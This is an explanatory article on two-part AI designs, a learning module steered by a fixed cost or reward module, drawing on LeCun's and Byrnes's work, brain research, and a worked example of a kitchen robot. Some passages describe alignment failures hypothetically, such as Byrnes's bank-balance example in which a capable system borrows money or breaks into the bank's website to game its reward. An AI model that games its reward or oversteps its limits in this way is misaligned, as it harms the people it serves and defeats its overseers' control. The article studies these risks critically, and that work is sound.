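# Dual-system AI architectures with built-in values

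## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

A dual-system AI architecture with built-in values is a design for an artificial agent in two parts. The larger part, the learner, acquires knowledge from data or experience. The smaller part, the steering module, directs the learner using values or rules that its designers set in advance and that training does not change. The design is modeled on the brain, where, on one reading of neuroscience, structures beneath the cortex provide drives and reflexes while the cortex does the learning. Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta when he published his version, and Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, have developed the idea in the most detail. Proponents hope that people could rely on a small component whose contents they chose, even after the large one has grown too complicated for anyone to check.

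### One decision by a household robot

A robot that cooks and cleans in a family home is an invented example, but domestic robots come up often in this literature. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) lists them among the machines society still lacks because we don't yet have systems that can learn a reliable picture of the world and plan long sequences of actions.

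Suppose a robot has to carry a pan of boiling water from the stove to the sink, and a toddler is sitting on the floor between them. The robot's learner is a large neural network trained on a lot of video and months of moving around kitchens. Its steering module is a short program that takes a description of a situation and returns a number for harm to people, where zero means no harm and higher numbers mean more harm. The program measures harm crudely, by checking for hot or sharp things near a human body, hard contact, and screaming.

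*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a loop that the robot can follow to make its decision. Perception estimates the current state from the camera input. A component called the actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the learner predicts the states that would follow. The robot then adds up the costs of those states to get the total F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]), where C(s[t]) is the cost of the predicted state at step t. The actor looks for sequences with a lower total until it can find no better one, and the robot carries out only the first action or first few actions of the best sequence. It stores the states and their costs in memory, then repeats the loop with new camera input.

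Suppose the designers add 1 for every second the job takes to the harm score for that second. Walking straight across takes four seconds, and for two of them the pan is above the child, at a harm score of 10 each, so the total is 24. Going round the table takes nine seconds and passes within the child's reach once, at a score of 2, for a total of 11. Waiting for the child to wander off would take about forty seconds, plus four to walk across, for a total of about 44. The robot sets off round the table because that total is the lowest. One step later the child crawls away, so the straight route is now clear as well as short, and the robot switches to it.

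The robot's choice of route depended on how much weight to give a scald relative to a second of delay, which the designers had to choose. If they had made every harm score ten times smaller, the total penalty would have been 6 for the straight route and 9.2 for the detour. The robot would then have worked as designed and carried boiling water over the toddler's head.

*Prediction* means estimating something the system has not observed, such as where the child will be in three seconds. A network can practise this without human labels. The training procedure hides part of the input, and the network adjusts until it fills the gap well from the rest. The *world model* is the learner's internal model of what will follow from an action, and *planning* is using those predictions to search through possible actions instead of trying them out. LeCun gives the example of a car taking a bend. A system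 that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to find out that too much speed ends badly, whereas a person with a feel for physics foresees the skid. In the kitchen, each failed attempt could cause a burn. Engineers have planned this way since the 1950s, under the name model-predictive control, but they usually wrote the model themselves, whereas LeCun wants the machine to learn it.

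A *reward* is a number the steering module assigns to what is happening now. The system uses it to train the learner. LeCun instead uses an *intrinsic cost*, a fixed score of how bad a state is for the agent, so a low cost corresponds to a high reward.

Neither number covers a pan left on the edge of the counter with its handle sticking out. The harm module returns zero because nobody is hurt yet, but someone may be hurt ten minutes later. The designs therefore add a *critic*, a learned part that predicts future reward or cost. LeCun's version trains on memory. It takes an old state, looks up the cost that came some time afterwards, and adjusts itself to predict that cost from that state. After a few accidents or near misses, the critic gives the protruding handle a bad score. The robot now has two evaluators (an evaluator is anything that scores states, plans or thoughts). Only one of them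 is fixed, so a good part of the robot's judgement is learned even though it has built-in values.

An *innate value bias*, or innate drive, is a tendency, present before learning, to score some situations as better or worse than others. The robot has one against hot things near skin from the moment it is switched on, before its network can tell a child from a chair. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2022) separates such drives from explicit goals. Wanting to get out of debt, for example, is a goal that develops from drives and learned knowledge together, not from an inborn circuit for debt. Similarly, a drive related to altruism is whatever machinery leads people to sometimes find generous acts worth doing for their own sake, and it does not contain the dictionary concept of altruism.

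### Three ways a fixed module can act

In the kitchen example, the steering module scored imagined futures before the arm moved. It could instead have taken control of the arm during the action or trained the learner afterward. These three arrangements fail in different ways, and people arguing for the architecture often switch between them, so it helps to distinguish them.

**Plan scoring** happens before the robot moves and is central to LeCun's design. In principle it offers the most protection, because the system can reject a plan before it hurts anyone. But it depends heavily on the learner. If the world model fails to predict that the child will stand up, the harm module evaluates a future with no accident and returns a harm score of zero. The module also has to interpret predicted states in whatever internal code the learner has developed.

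**Training rewards** come after real events. The water splashes, the child cries, the module outputs a large negative number, and the learning algorithm changes the network so that it does less of whatever led to the accident. When the robot next carries a pan, the module may affect the decision only through the habits and expectations it has already shaped. Byrnes emphasises this arrangement most. He points out that the same learning algorithm can master chess under one reward and Go under another, and he explains the difference between a squirrel's learned behaviour and a person's in a similar way. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), which announces a revision of his work, describes a future machine of this kind as having a "reward function slot" in its source code. Programmers can put whatever they like in the slot, but Byrnes holds that no one yet knows what would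 make the machine care whether people live or die.

**Overrides** block or replace what the learner would have done. For example, a force sensor in the robot's wrist could cut power to the motors whenever the hand presses on something soft beyond a set limit. The cutoff works from the first day, and the learner's plans cannot prevent it. Byrnes's animal example is the mouse, which apparently has a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to a circuit for running away. He thinks this kind of direct control makes sense where an action must work from birth or a single mistake is fatal. However, overrides respond only to situations the designers foresaw. LeCun prefers objectives to pre-programmed behaviours for much the same reason. Unexpected conditions can make a preset response useless, while an agent with an objective can look for another way to meet it.

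Real proposals mix the three, and a single robot can shift from one to another over time. In LeCun's design, planning is slow and occupies the agent's only world model. The system therefore trains a quick policy to copy the results of its planning, then acts on that policy without running the world model or using the cost module to choose actions. A robot that once compared three routes past the toddler now takes its usual route. The cost module still scores the robot's current state and stores the result for later training. A safety argument based on plan scoring may therefore hold in the robot's first week but no longer apply a few months later.

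### What the idea is not

The phrase "dual-system" suggests Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking, or System 1 and System 2, which De Neys, in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, describes as a more intuitive and a more deliberate mode of processing. The proposal instead separates the part of the machine that learns from a fixed module. LeCun does use Kahneman's labels for the quick policy and the slow planner just described, but he places both in the actor, which belongs to the part that learns. The speed of a process doesn't show who set the values behind it. A robot may well have learned the fast movement of catching a falling cup, and it relies heavily on the fixed module when it slowly compares routes across a kitchen.

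The proposal differs from how developers mostly align language models now, which is to train a single network to behave well. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) says the dominant approach embeds values implicitly in a model's weights by optimising for preferences. The same weights then hold both the model's knowledge and its values, so a designer has no separate component to inspect or lock. The paper instead proposes an independent module whose signals guide a frozen language model. This provides a separate component, but that component can still get its values from training, so separation alone does not make the values built-in in the sense used here.

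Adam Marblestone, a scientist who works across neuroscience and AI, concedes in a 2025 essay for the magazine *Asterisk* that Byrnes's picture of the brain would be of little use to AI safety if large language models turn out to need neither continual learning nor an explicit world model. Byrnes thinks that today's language models will not scale to true general intelligence, while Marblestone leaves the question open.

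### Where the idea came from

None of the ideas in the proposal is new. LeCun wrote that almost all the ideas in his paper had appeared elsewhere, and Byrnes credits Jeff Hawkins, Dileep George and Elon Musk with similar two-part accounts. Work that applies these ideas to the values of machines starts around 2016.

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) argued for separating an agent's cognitive capacities from its goal structure, and looked for the goals in what mammals share. They drew on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's list of seven emotional systems (seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play), most of which he traces to regions below the cortex. They offered mammalian values as a rough first guess for an AI to refine by watching people, which is nearly the opposite of a module that never changes. Later writers sometimes read more into the paper than it contains.

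Byrnes (2020), in *Inner alignment in the brain*, drew the split more sharply, between a neocortex that learns and plans and a subcortex that computes the rewards that guide it. His running example was fear of spiders. An old visual system in the midbrain reacts to a dark scuttling shape, and the cortex builds on that reaction to learn the rich category "spider". In notes he added later, Byrnes moved the boundary between the two parts and withdrew one of the reward rules he had proposed.

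Both main versions date from 2022. Byrnes published a series of fifteen posts on the safety of brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence built on the brain's principles of learning). Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlined LeCun's architecture in February, and the full position paper followed in June.

The theory gained wider attention later, when Byrnes discussed learning and steering systems on the Future of Life Institute Podcast in April 2025 and Marblestone's essay brought it to general readers. The essay connected the theory with a remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had become more hopeful about alignment because maternal instinct lets a baby control a more intelligent mother. In September 2026, *Artificial Id* proposed coupling a separate source of drive to a general-purpose reasoner. Its drive adapts through consequences,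 whereas LeCun's stays fixed. Its experiments test only the drive, not the combined system.

### The argument in four premises

No single author states the case for the architecture in quite this form, but it comes down to four claims:

1. Capability comes from learning, so the large part needs no hand-written knowledge of the world.
2. Designers can specify values separately from that capability.
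3. The part that holds the values can stay fixed while the learner changes.
4. The fixed part can go on directing a learner far more capable than itself.

Later sections test these premises, some of which are more secure than others. LeCun, Byrnes and Marblestone all accept that capability comes from learning, but that alone does not make a system safe. Hawkins, as Byrnes paraphrases him, finds this premise reassuring because a cortex without drives has no goals and is about as dangerous as a map. Byrnes replies that nobody intends to run a cortex without drives. The finished machine will have both parts, so its safety depends on a steering module that somebody still has to design.

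To argue that values can be separate from intelligence, Sarma and Hay rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The thesis makes separation possible in principle, but it doesn't show that anyone can write the values down. Their own example suggests how an attempt might fail. A domestic robot correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious, misses what the animal means to its owners, and serves it for dinner. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more strongly that hard-coded goals or rules are bound to fall short because values are so complex and so largely implicit. The paper nonetheless expresses little concern about AI seizing power, on the ground that AI has no drive of its own to survive or grow. That argument is weaker for robots with built-in hunger and pain, both of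 which LeCun suggests.

LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost module must be immutable to prevent an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. Keeping the module itself fixed is simple, but the critic keeps learning, and in LeCun's design another component can change how much each built-in drive counts from one task to the next.

The sharpest dispute concerns the last premise. Byrnes imagines a system rewarded for the balance of a bank account. He expects this to work well while the system is not very clever, and to fail catastrophically once it can borrow the money or break into the bank's website. In a reply to LeCun, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that nobody can yet write an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect a highly capable machine to be controllable or to care about people. He grants that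 kind motives are possible in principle, since some mechanism in the human brain produces them, but adds that nobody knows for sure that the technical problem can be solved. Hinton's example of a mother and baby is more encouraging, because the baby does steer the mother despite being weaker. Marblestone thinks the brain's mechanism is worth looking for, but warns that even a perfect account of how brains steer themselves might not apply to a superintelligence. The comparison with a mother is limited because she is not that much cleverer than her child will be, and evolution had a very long time to get her instinct right.

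## What the brain shows about separating learning from steering

Much of the case for a two-part machine, including Hinton's example of a mother and baby, is an argument from biology. This argument depends on the brain being split between learning and steering. If it is, then a small, mostly fixed system can direct a large learned one, at least in animals. Otherwise, engineers could still try to build such a machine, but they would have no working example.

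### Learning from scratch

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each region *learns from scratch*. A region does this if its outputs are at first no more helpful to the animal than chance, and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2022) compares such a region to a neural network with random starting weights, or to an empty flash drive. The hippocampus, which stores memories, is a clear example because it can't help an animal that has nothing to remember yet.

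The regions that pass make up what Byrnes calls the Learning Subsystem. They are the cortex (which he defines broadly to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala), the striatum deeper in the forebrain, and the cerebellum at the back of the head. The cortex and striatum fill about 80% of the human brain by volume and the cerebellum about 10%. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, takes up less than 10%. Byrnes originally put the Learning Subsystem's share at 96%, but lowered it to "more than 90%" in 2024 after deciding that the thalamus and parts of the pallidum did not belong in it.

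By this test, Byrnes rules out only innate skills that work before any learning. A region that learns from scratch can still have innate learning rules, an innate wiring plan and different learning speeds in different places. Byrnes would accept even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex. The test also doesn't sort behaviours into innate and acquired. Suppose a bird's brainstem can recognise a good song but doesn't specify how to sing one, and the learning part of the brain works that out by trial and error. People would rightly call the song instinctive, although the bird had to learn it.

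Animals with more flexible behaviour tend to have proportionally larger learning subsystems. *Two subsystems* reports that the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of brain volume in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. This comparison can't establish the fourth premise, that a fixed steering subsystem can keep directing a learning subsystem as it grows, because evolution changed the steering subsystem too.

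### Newborns and cell types

If Byrnes is right, the useful things a newborn does must come mostly from the Steering Subsystem. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. In their view, early childhood researchers have often credited the cortex with what the brainstem does.

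Evidence from babies is hard to use, though. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns really copy an adult who sticks out a tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out their tongues. Babies also start learning early. A three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn from, and some learning may happen in the womb.

Newer evidence comes from counting cell types. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) took tissue from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice and measured gene activity in about 4.39 million cell nuclei. They sorted the nuclei into groups, splitting each group as long as at least three marker genes distinguished the parts, and ended with 4,998 groups, 97% of them neuronal. When they mapped the groups onto brain slices, the midbrain had the greatest variety,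 followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla in the hindbrain.

A second atlas from the same month, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023), found much the same pattern. It sorted about 4 million mouse cells into 5,322 groups, and the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain again had the most. The cortex, hippocampus and smell areas together are 4 to 15 times larger than the other major structures, but they had only a moderate number of groups.

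Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who both worked on the first atlas, think the split between learning and steering explains this. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) argues that learning regions grow by copying the same module, much as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding more of the same units. Steering regions have many unrelated jobs, and each needs its own circuit. To control swallowing, for example, the brainstem has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while tracking breathing, or food will go down the airway.

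They express the difference as a power law. The number of cell types in a region grows roughly as N^a, where N is the number of neurons and a is below 1 in learning regions and above 1 in steering regions. In a made-up example, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many cell types if a were 0.5, and 1,000 times as many if a were 1.5.

This interpretation is reasonable, but the atlases don't establish it. Gene activity can distinguish two neurons without showing what either computes or whether it learns. Yao and colleagues also found that the many cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain closely resemble each other, while the cortex and cerebellum have fewer types that differ more sharply. A single area of cortex contains more types than many of the small clusters of cells in the lower brain. The lower brain's variety therefore comes largely from having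 so many of these clusters, each with its own cell types.

The two teams also disagree about how these regions evolved. Yao and colleagues suggest that the lower regions handle survival and have changed little, while the upper ones diversified faster. Chen and Macosko think evolution keeps adding new cell types to the steering regions but mostly copies old ones in the cortex. Their preprint shouldn't count as independent support for Byrnes, because they credit him with inspiring the two-subsystem idea and helping with the writing.

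### Circuits that carry drives

Experiments on particular circuits get closer to the question, because they can show a drive at work.

Mammals have two visual systems, the visual cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Marblestone's *Asterisk* essay describes the colliculus as mostly innate and quick to detect motion, faces and threats. Byrnes says he would put two sensory systems into an artificial mind on purpose, in reply to the neuroscientist David Linden, who has cited this kind of duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design. A dark shape expanding overhead triggers a mouse's inborn flight from birds. Evolution can wire that reaction only to cells that do the same job in every mouse, such as those in the colliculus. Cells in the visual cortex get their jobs by learning, so the genome cannot specify which of them, if any, will come to represent expanding dark shapes.

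The same reasoning explains why the kitchen robot's harm module needed its own crude detectors for heat and screaming. But a crude detector, such as one for dark shapes, can't recognise debt or an insult, so Byrnes proposes that learned circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, connect drives to such ideas.

Drives can be social too. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days and measured how much time the animals spent together in a ten-minute reunion. All six strains they tested sought more contact after isolation, though some much more than others. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

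The researchers recorded from a small part of the hypothalamus and found one set of neurons that was active while a mouse was alone and another that became active when it had company. They used light to switch the isolation neurons on in mice that had company, and these mice sought out other mice. They also avoided the chamber where the light came on, which suggests that the feeling is unpleasant. Switching the same neurons off in isolated mice weakened the rebound.

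This is strong evidence for a hypothalamic drive towards company, and the differences between strains point to a genetic contribution. It is weaker evidence for the whole theory, because the mice were adults that had always lived with other mice before the experiments, and the experiments mainly tracked changes in behaviour, not what the cortex learned from the drive. Mice also need touch to satisfy the drive, and a drive for touch may keep a group together without making any mouse care how the others are doing.

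A study of mating shows that innate triggers can be crude. In *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025) stimulated a different group of hypothalamic neurons in male mice. The males mounted females, other males, a ball and a toy mouse. They also did this in the dark, but not when their faces were numbed.

The team recorded from 2,300 neurons in nine brain regions to find where the brain combines arousal and touch. In one small region of the thalamus, about 40% of the neurons fired more when the mouse was both aroused and touching something than in either condition alone, compared with 5% to 15% in the other regions. So the final trigger is roughly "aroused, with something solid against the face". The light forced the arousal in this experiment, and a mouse left to itself uses other cues before it reaches that point. But the last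 step works mainly because the solid thing is usually another mouse. A designer who writes a similar rule for a machine is relying on its surroundings to make the intended target just as likely.

Under the theory, the steering part must also send many different training signals. Marblestone points to the fruit fly, which has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron (dopamine is a chemical messenger involved in reward learning). Each kind signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. He calls this suggestive, which seems about right. The wiring shows that a brain can have many separate teaching channels, but not that mammals use theirs as Byrnes proposes.

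A young songbird memorises an older tutor's song and practises it thousands of times. Marblestone describes dopamine neurons that respond when a note comes out closer to the tutor's version or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so the bird performs the song instead of correcting it.

This looks a lot like a steering signal that trains a learner. But the bird measures itself against a memory of one particular tutor, so the standard isn't innate. Byrnes, who discusses a 2016 study of these neurons by Gadagkar, says he doesn't know how the bird's brain judges its own success, or how much of the template is inborn. The drive to match a tutor seems to be innate, while the bird learns the tune. So even in one of the best-studied cases, the fixed and learned parts produce the reward together.

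### Objections to the split

Separating learning from steering may remind some readers of the *triune brain*, an idea Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. It held that the brain has a reptilian core beneath an emotional layer, with the rational neocortex on top as the latest addition. Neuroscientists have largely abandoned this idea. The earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three layers, and the layers don't match how the brain develops or functions.

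Byrnes calls the triune brain theory rubbish but admits that his own picture resembles it. He says the difference is that he sorts regions by whether they learn from scratch and makes no claim about which evolved first. Chen and Macosko make the same argument and add that the steering part also includes supposedly higher motives, such as compassion and curiosity. This argument answers the evolutionary objection to the triune theory, but it doesn't show that the new boundary is in the right place.

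The lower brain also learns, which is a more serious problem. In mice, a connection in the hypothalamus strengthens each time the animal wins a fight, making it more aggressive. Rats that repeatedly run dangerously short of salt develop a lasting appetite for it. The superior colliculus keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, and can correct them when an animal wears prism glasses.

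Byrnes counts these as adjustable settings. A tally of fights won is a single number, and it is unclear what scaling it up would mean, whereas a cortex has an enormous number of parameters and would probably work better with more. He accepts that there could be a grey area but says that every example he has met falls clearly on one side. This keeps learning separate from steering, but the steering system still changes. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social rank all alter the strength of an animal's drives. The brain is therefore a poor model for the immutable cost module that LeCun wants, and a better one for a module with a few adjustable settings, which somebody would have to keep within safe limits.

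Many researchers think the cortex starts out with more than learning rules. Byrnes says that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, disagree with him, as do people who compare evolution to pretraining a neural network. His best theoretical answer is that some brain cells mix their inputs in ways that seem random at small scales. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of these cells, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection. If the mixing is random, the cells that receive the mixed signals can make sense of them only by learning.

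A commenter on his post doubted that this holds in the cortex. When researchers keep an animal's eyelids closed so that it never sees anything, its visual cortex still contains neurons tuned to edges at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether that remains true without retinal waves, the bursts of activity that spread across the retina before the eyes open and could act as training data. The commenter answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. This supports Byrnes's view, since the tuning seems to depend on activity and not on wiring alone. It also means that evolution can influence what the cortex learns by providing its first training data.

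The commenter's deeper complaint was that a brain has no starting moment. Its cells migrate, connect and learn all at once, so whether a feature counts as initial or acquired may be a matter of taste. But the commenter also conceded that a program that did learn from scratch might end up working much like a brain. This concession matters more for AI than the dispute over the cortex, because engineers choose when training starts.

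### Beliefs and motives in a predictive brain

Jan Kulveit, who co-founded a group that studies systems made up of humans and AIs, raises a different objection, which would apply even if the anatomy were settled. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (Kulveit, 2018) starts from *predictive processing*, the theory that a brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and works to reduce its errors. It can do this by changing the prediction, which amounts to learning, or by changing the world to fit the prediction, which amounts to acting.

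On this theory, a motive is a kind of prediction. Some part of the mind tracks a variable, such as hunger or social status, and predicts that it will be at the desired level. The gap between that level and the actual one then prompts action. Motives therefore affect the world only through a large model full of beliefs, and Kulveit concludes that motives and beliefs can hardly be separated. For example, someone who firmly expects to fail may act in ways that bring failure about, because failing makes the prediction come true. It is unclear whether this expectation is a belief or a motive.

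If this is right, a designer can't simply put values and knowledge in separate components. However, Kulveit calls the model a best guess and acknowledges having no formal training in neuroscience. A commenter replied that predictive processing can describe goal-directed behaviour, and that the difficulty of separating values from knowledge isn't unique to it. In standard decision theory, different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same choices, so behaviour alone can't reveal which combination an agent has.

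Kulveit and Byrnes also disagree less than they first appear to. Kulveit suspects that genes insert a reward signal into the system through responses in the body and the lower brain, which is roughly the job Byrnes gives the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes agrees that adult goals mix innate drives with learned content. The objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that drives have a separate source, but it gives much stronger reason to doubt that inspecting that source would reveal a mature system's goals. Engineers who built a separate steering module and understood every line of it would still have to examine the learner to find out what those goals are.

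### The argument from human beings

Proponents' most persuasive evidence may be human behaviour rather than anatomy. Humans are intelligent and have innate drives, and most of them come to care to some degree about other people's suffering, so some mechanism must make this combination possible. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) calls humans an attractive model for safe AI partly because they can cooperate as well as think. It also notes that humans wage war and favour their own families and political camps, and it recommends copying only selected features of the brain.

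The human case proves that some drives, in some surroundings, can produce compassion in most people. But people don't reliably pursue what evolution selected for. Natural selection favours genes that leave descendants, but it couldn't attach a reward to the idea of having descendants, because that idea, if it forms at all, forms somewhere in the learner that the genome can't specify. Byrnes makes the same point about the visual cortex. People instead have drives towards sex and affection, which for most of history led to children anyway. Contraception lets them satisfy those drives without having children. Few people would call this a malfunction, and by human standards it is often a good thing. But the designers of an AI would be in evolution's position, because the system they built need not share their purpose.

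Chen and Macosko describe similar mismatches in food and animal migration, where a drive has stayed the same but its surroundings have changed. Refined sugar satisfies an appetite that once led people to nutritious food. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature, so as the climate warms, the herds' migration no longer matches the plants' growth.

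Fasting is a different case, because nothing has changed and the drive is not mistaken. Being underfed makes people hungry and makes food more rewarding, yet some still fast for a religious festival or a political protest. Other drives, such as the wish for approval or sympathy for a cause, may well motivate the decision. But nobody could have predicted a hunger strike from a description of the hypothalamus. For a designer, this flexibility is both useful and risky, since a machine might set aside a built-in concern for human safety in the same way.

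Drives can also attach to the wrong object. A gosling that hatches in front of a person may follow that person as if they were its mother. Its urge to follow is intact, but the learner has directed it at the wrong individual, and the attachment can be hard to undo. A robot with an innate drive to look after its family would likewise have to learn from early experience who its family is.

In some people the drives seem to differ. Byrnes writes that he has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well, and that they understood the world and themselves but seemed to lack some of the usual social instincts. This is an anecdote, and psychopathy has more than one possible explanation. If Byrnes has read it correctly, it supports the second premise, because it shows that capability and values can vary separately in a human brain. It also undercuts any hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine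 would become kind without being given a reason to.

Human decency has causes other than drives. As Mineault and colleagues note, even identical twins can live very different lives, and societies encourage good conduct and discourage harm. People develop compassion over years of depending on others and living among people of roughly equal strength who can object or retaliate. A machine could have a perfect copy of the human drives but develop under none of these conditions.

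## A fixed cost consulted during planning

In Yann LeCun's architecture, designers write a fixed cost, and the machine uses it to compare predicted futures whenever it plans. The architecture relies on this cost, rather than on an upbringing among people, to make the machine behave well. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, wrote that guardrail objectives can make such systems "safe by construction", a stronger claim than developers of language models usually make.

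### From camera to action

In the planning loop described earlier, *perception* estimates the current state. It leaves out most of the scene because most details are irrelevant to the task, such as the pattern on the kitchen tiles when a robot is carrying boiling water.

The *world model* predicts what follows from an action and fills in what the sensors miss, such as the half of the toddler behind a table leg. Often several next states are possible, so LeCun adds a *latent variable* to represent whatever the current state leaves open. Depending on its value, the model predicts that the child stays put or stands up. With two possibilities at each step, there are 1,024 futures over ten steps, and LeCun accepts in his 2022 paper that a planner has to prune them.

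Every module is *differentiable*, which means the machine can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. The *actor* can therefore improve a plan without trial and error, by working backwards from the cost, through the predicted states, to the actions. It might find that swinging the pan a little further left would lower the total cost. This works best when the cost changes smoothly. For an either-or choice, such as which side of the table to pass, the actor can use tree search, the method behind many game-playing programs.

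The *cost module* scores each predicted state with a weighted sum:

C(s) = u[1] × IC[1](s) + … + u[k] × IC[k](s) + v[1] × TC[1](s) + … + v[m] × TC[m](s)

Each IC term is a fixed part of the intrinsic cost, such as the cost of an overloaded joint, a low battery or being close to a fire. Each TC term is part of the trainable critic, which in the simplest version is trained to reduce the squared error in its predictions of later cost. The critic reduces the planner's work, since the planner can look five seconds ahead and use the critic to estimate the cost after that. The critic can also measure progress towards a subgoal, such as getting a nut onto a screw.

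The weights u and v come from the *configurator*, which sets up all the other modules for the task at hand.

For long tasks, LeCun stacks several levels of prediction, and the plan at each level sets the goal for the level below. In his slides' example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the upper level aims for the airport and a lower one gets the traveller down to the street and into a taxi. The slides put a guardrail at every level. A detector for hot surfaces might work at the lowest level, but it has nothing to measure in a state as abstract as "at the airport", so designers would presumably have to write different safety terms for different levels. The 2022 paper calls hierarchical planning a largely unsolved problem even without safety terms.

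### Predicting without producing a picture

LeCun's preferred world model is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. During training, one encoder turns a stretch of video into a representation (a set of numbers that summarises it), and another does the same for the stretch that follows. A predictor learns to predict the second representation from the first. Meta AI lists four aims for this training. Each representation should carry as much information as possible about its own input, the second should be easy to predict from the first, and the predictor should use the latent variable as little as possible. If the representations didn't have to carry information, the encoders could produce the same numbers for every video, and the predictions would be perfect but useless because they would contain nothing about the video.

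A JEPA never produces the next video frame, so it is not generative in the strict sense. A generative video model has to fill in every pixel, and LeCun thinks this wastes effort on details that are unpredictable or unnecessary, such as the position of each leaf on roadside trees. A JEPA can still predict several different futures, and can loosely be said to imagine them, though it does not produce video of them.

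The choice affects safety because the fixed cost scores the representation rather than the scene itself. One way a JEPA copes with uncertainty is to drop information that is hard to predict, which can include a toddler's movements as well as the motion of leaves. The demand for informative representations counters this tendency, and the latent variable can carry some of the remaining uncertainty, but none of the four training aims gives special importance to signs that someone may get hurt. If the encoder drops the small shift of weight before a child stands up, no guardrail term can recover that information.

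Explicit plans should at least be easier to inspect. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay on the 2022 paper, argues that if people could read the world model's hidden states, they could check a plan for catastrophic outcomes before the machine acts. A commenter replied that reading those states looks extraordinarily hard, though even harder in other designs. The Harvard slides do show pictures that a separately trained decoder made from a video JEPA's representations. But a decoder can fill gaps with plausible detail, so a harmless-looking picture would be weak evidence that the plan is harmless.

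### Two routes to the sink

The Harvard slides divide the cost by purpose. A *task cost* measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and *guardrail costs* measure harm. The task cost applies to the final state. The guardrail costs apply to every state along the way, because a robot that scalds someone and then reaches the sink has still scalded someone. The planning problem is to choose the actions a[0], …, a[T−1] that minimise

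Task(s[T]) + w × (G(s[1]) + G(s[2]) + … + G(s[T]))

where G is the guardrail cost, w is its weight and each s[t] is a state that the world model predicts.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a robot has only two routes, and replace the guardrail sum with a single predicted probability of injury:

total cost = task cost + 10 × predicted risk of injury

| Route and forecast | Task cost | Predicted risk | Total |
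|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Short route, correct forecast | 2 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Short route, mistaken forecast | 2 | 0.1 | 3 |

With a correct forecast, the robot takes the long route. If the world model puts the risk of the short route at 0.1 when it is really 0.5, the robot takes the short route, and someone gets hurt on half of such trips. This happens because the forecast is wrong, even though the guardrail is intact and the planner has correctly minimized the predicted cost.

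### What "by construction" can guarantee

The architecture can guarantee at most that the machine chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Even this requires the search to find the best plan, which may be very difficult in practice, according to the 2022 paper. The architecture can't guarantee real outcomes, because they also depend on whether the predictions are right and whether the guardrail measures the right thing.

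Even with perfect forecasts, the robot takes the short route whenever its risk of injury is below 30%. If it correctly predicts a 20% chance of injury, the short route totals 4 and the robot still takes it. Because the guardrail is only one term in a sum, it discourages harm without forbidding it. Raising the weight from 10 to 1,000 lowers the break-even risk to 0.3%, but it also increases the effect of false alarms. A mistaken 1% risk on the long route would now add 10 to its total.

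A designer could instead reject every plan whose predicted risk is above a limit. With a limit of 1%, the robot would reject the short route under either forecast in the table, but it would accept the route if the world model put the risk at 0.5%. The robot would also need a safe fallback for when every plan exceeds the limit, and standing still with a pan of boiling water may not be safe. It is unclear from the slides which arrangement LeCun intends. In them, the system "must satisfy" its objectives, which suggests a limit, but the planner also minimises them, which makes risk a penalty to be weighed against other objectives.

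The slides allow for planning by the worst case instead of the average. If one of the predicted futures has the child standing up and getting burned, a worst-case planner treats the risk of the short route as 1, for a total of 12. This protects against getting the odds wrong, but only in the futures that the world model produces and the planner keeps. Pruning is likely to remove the rare ones, which may include the accidents.

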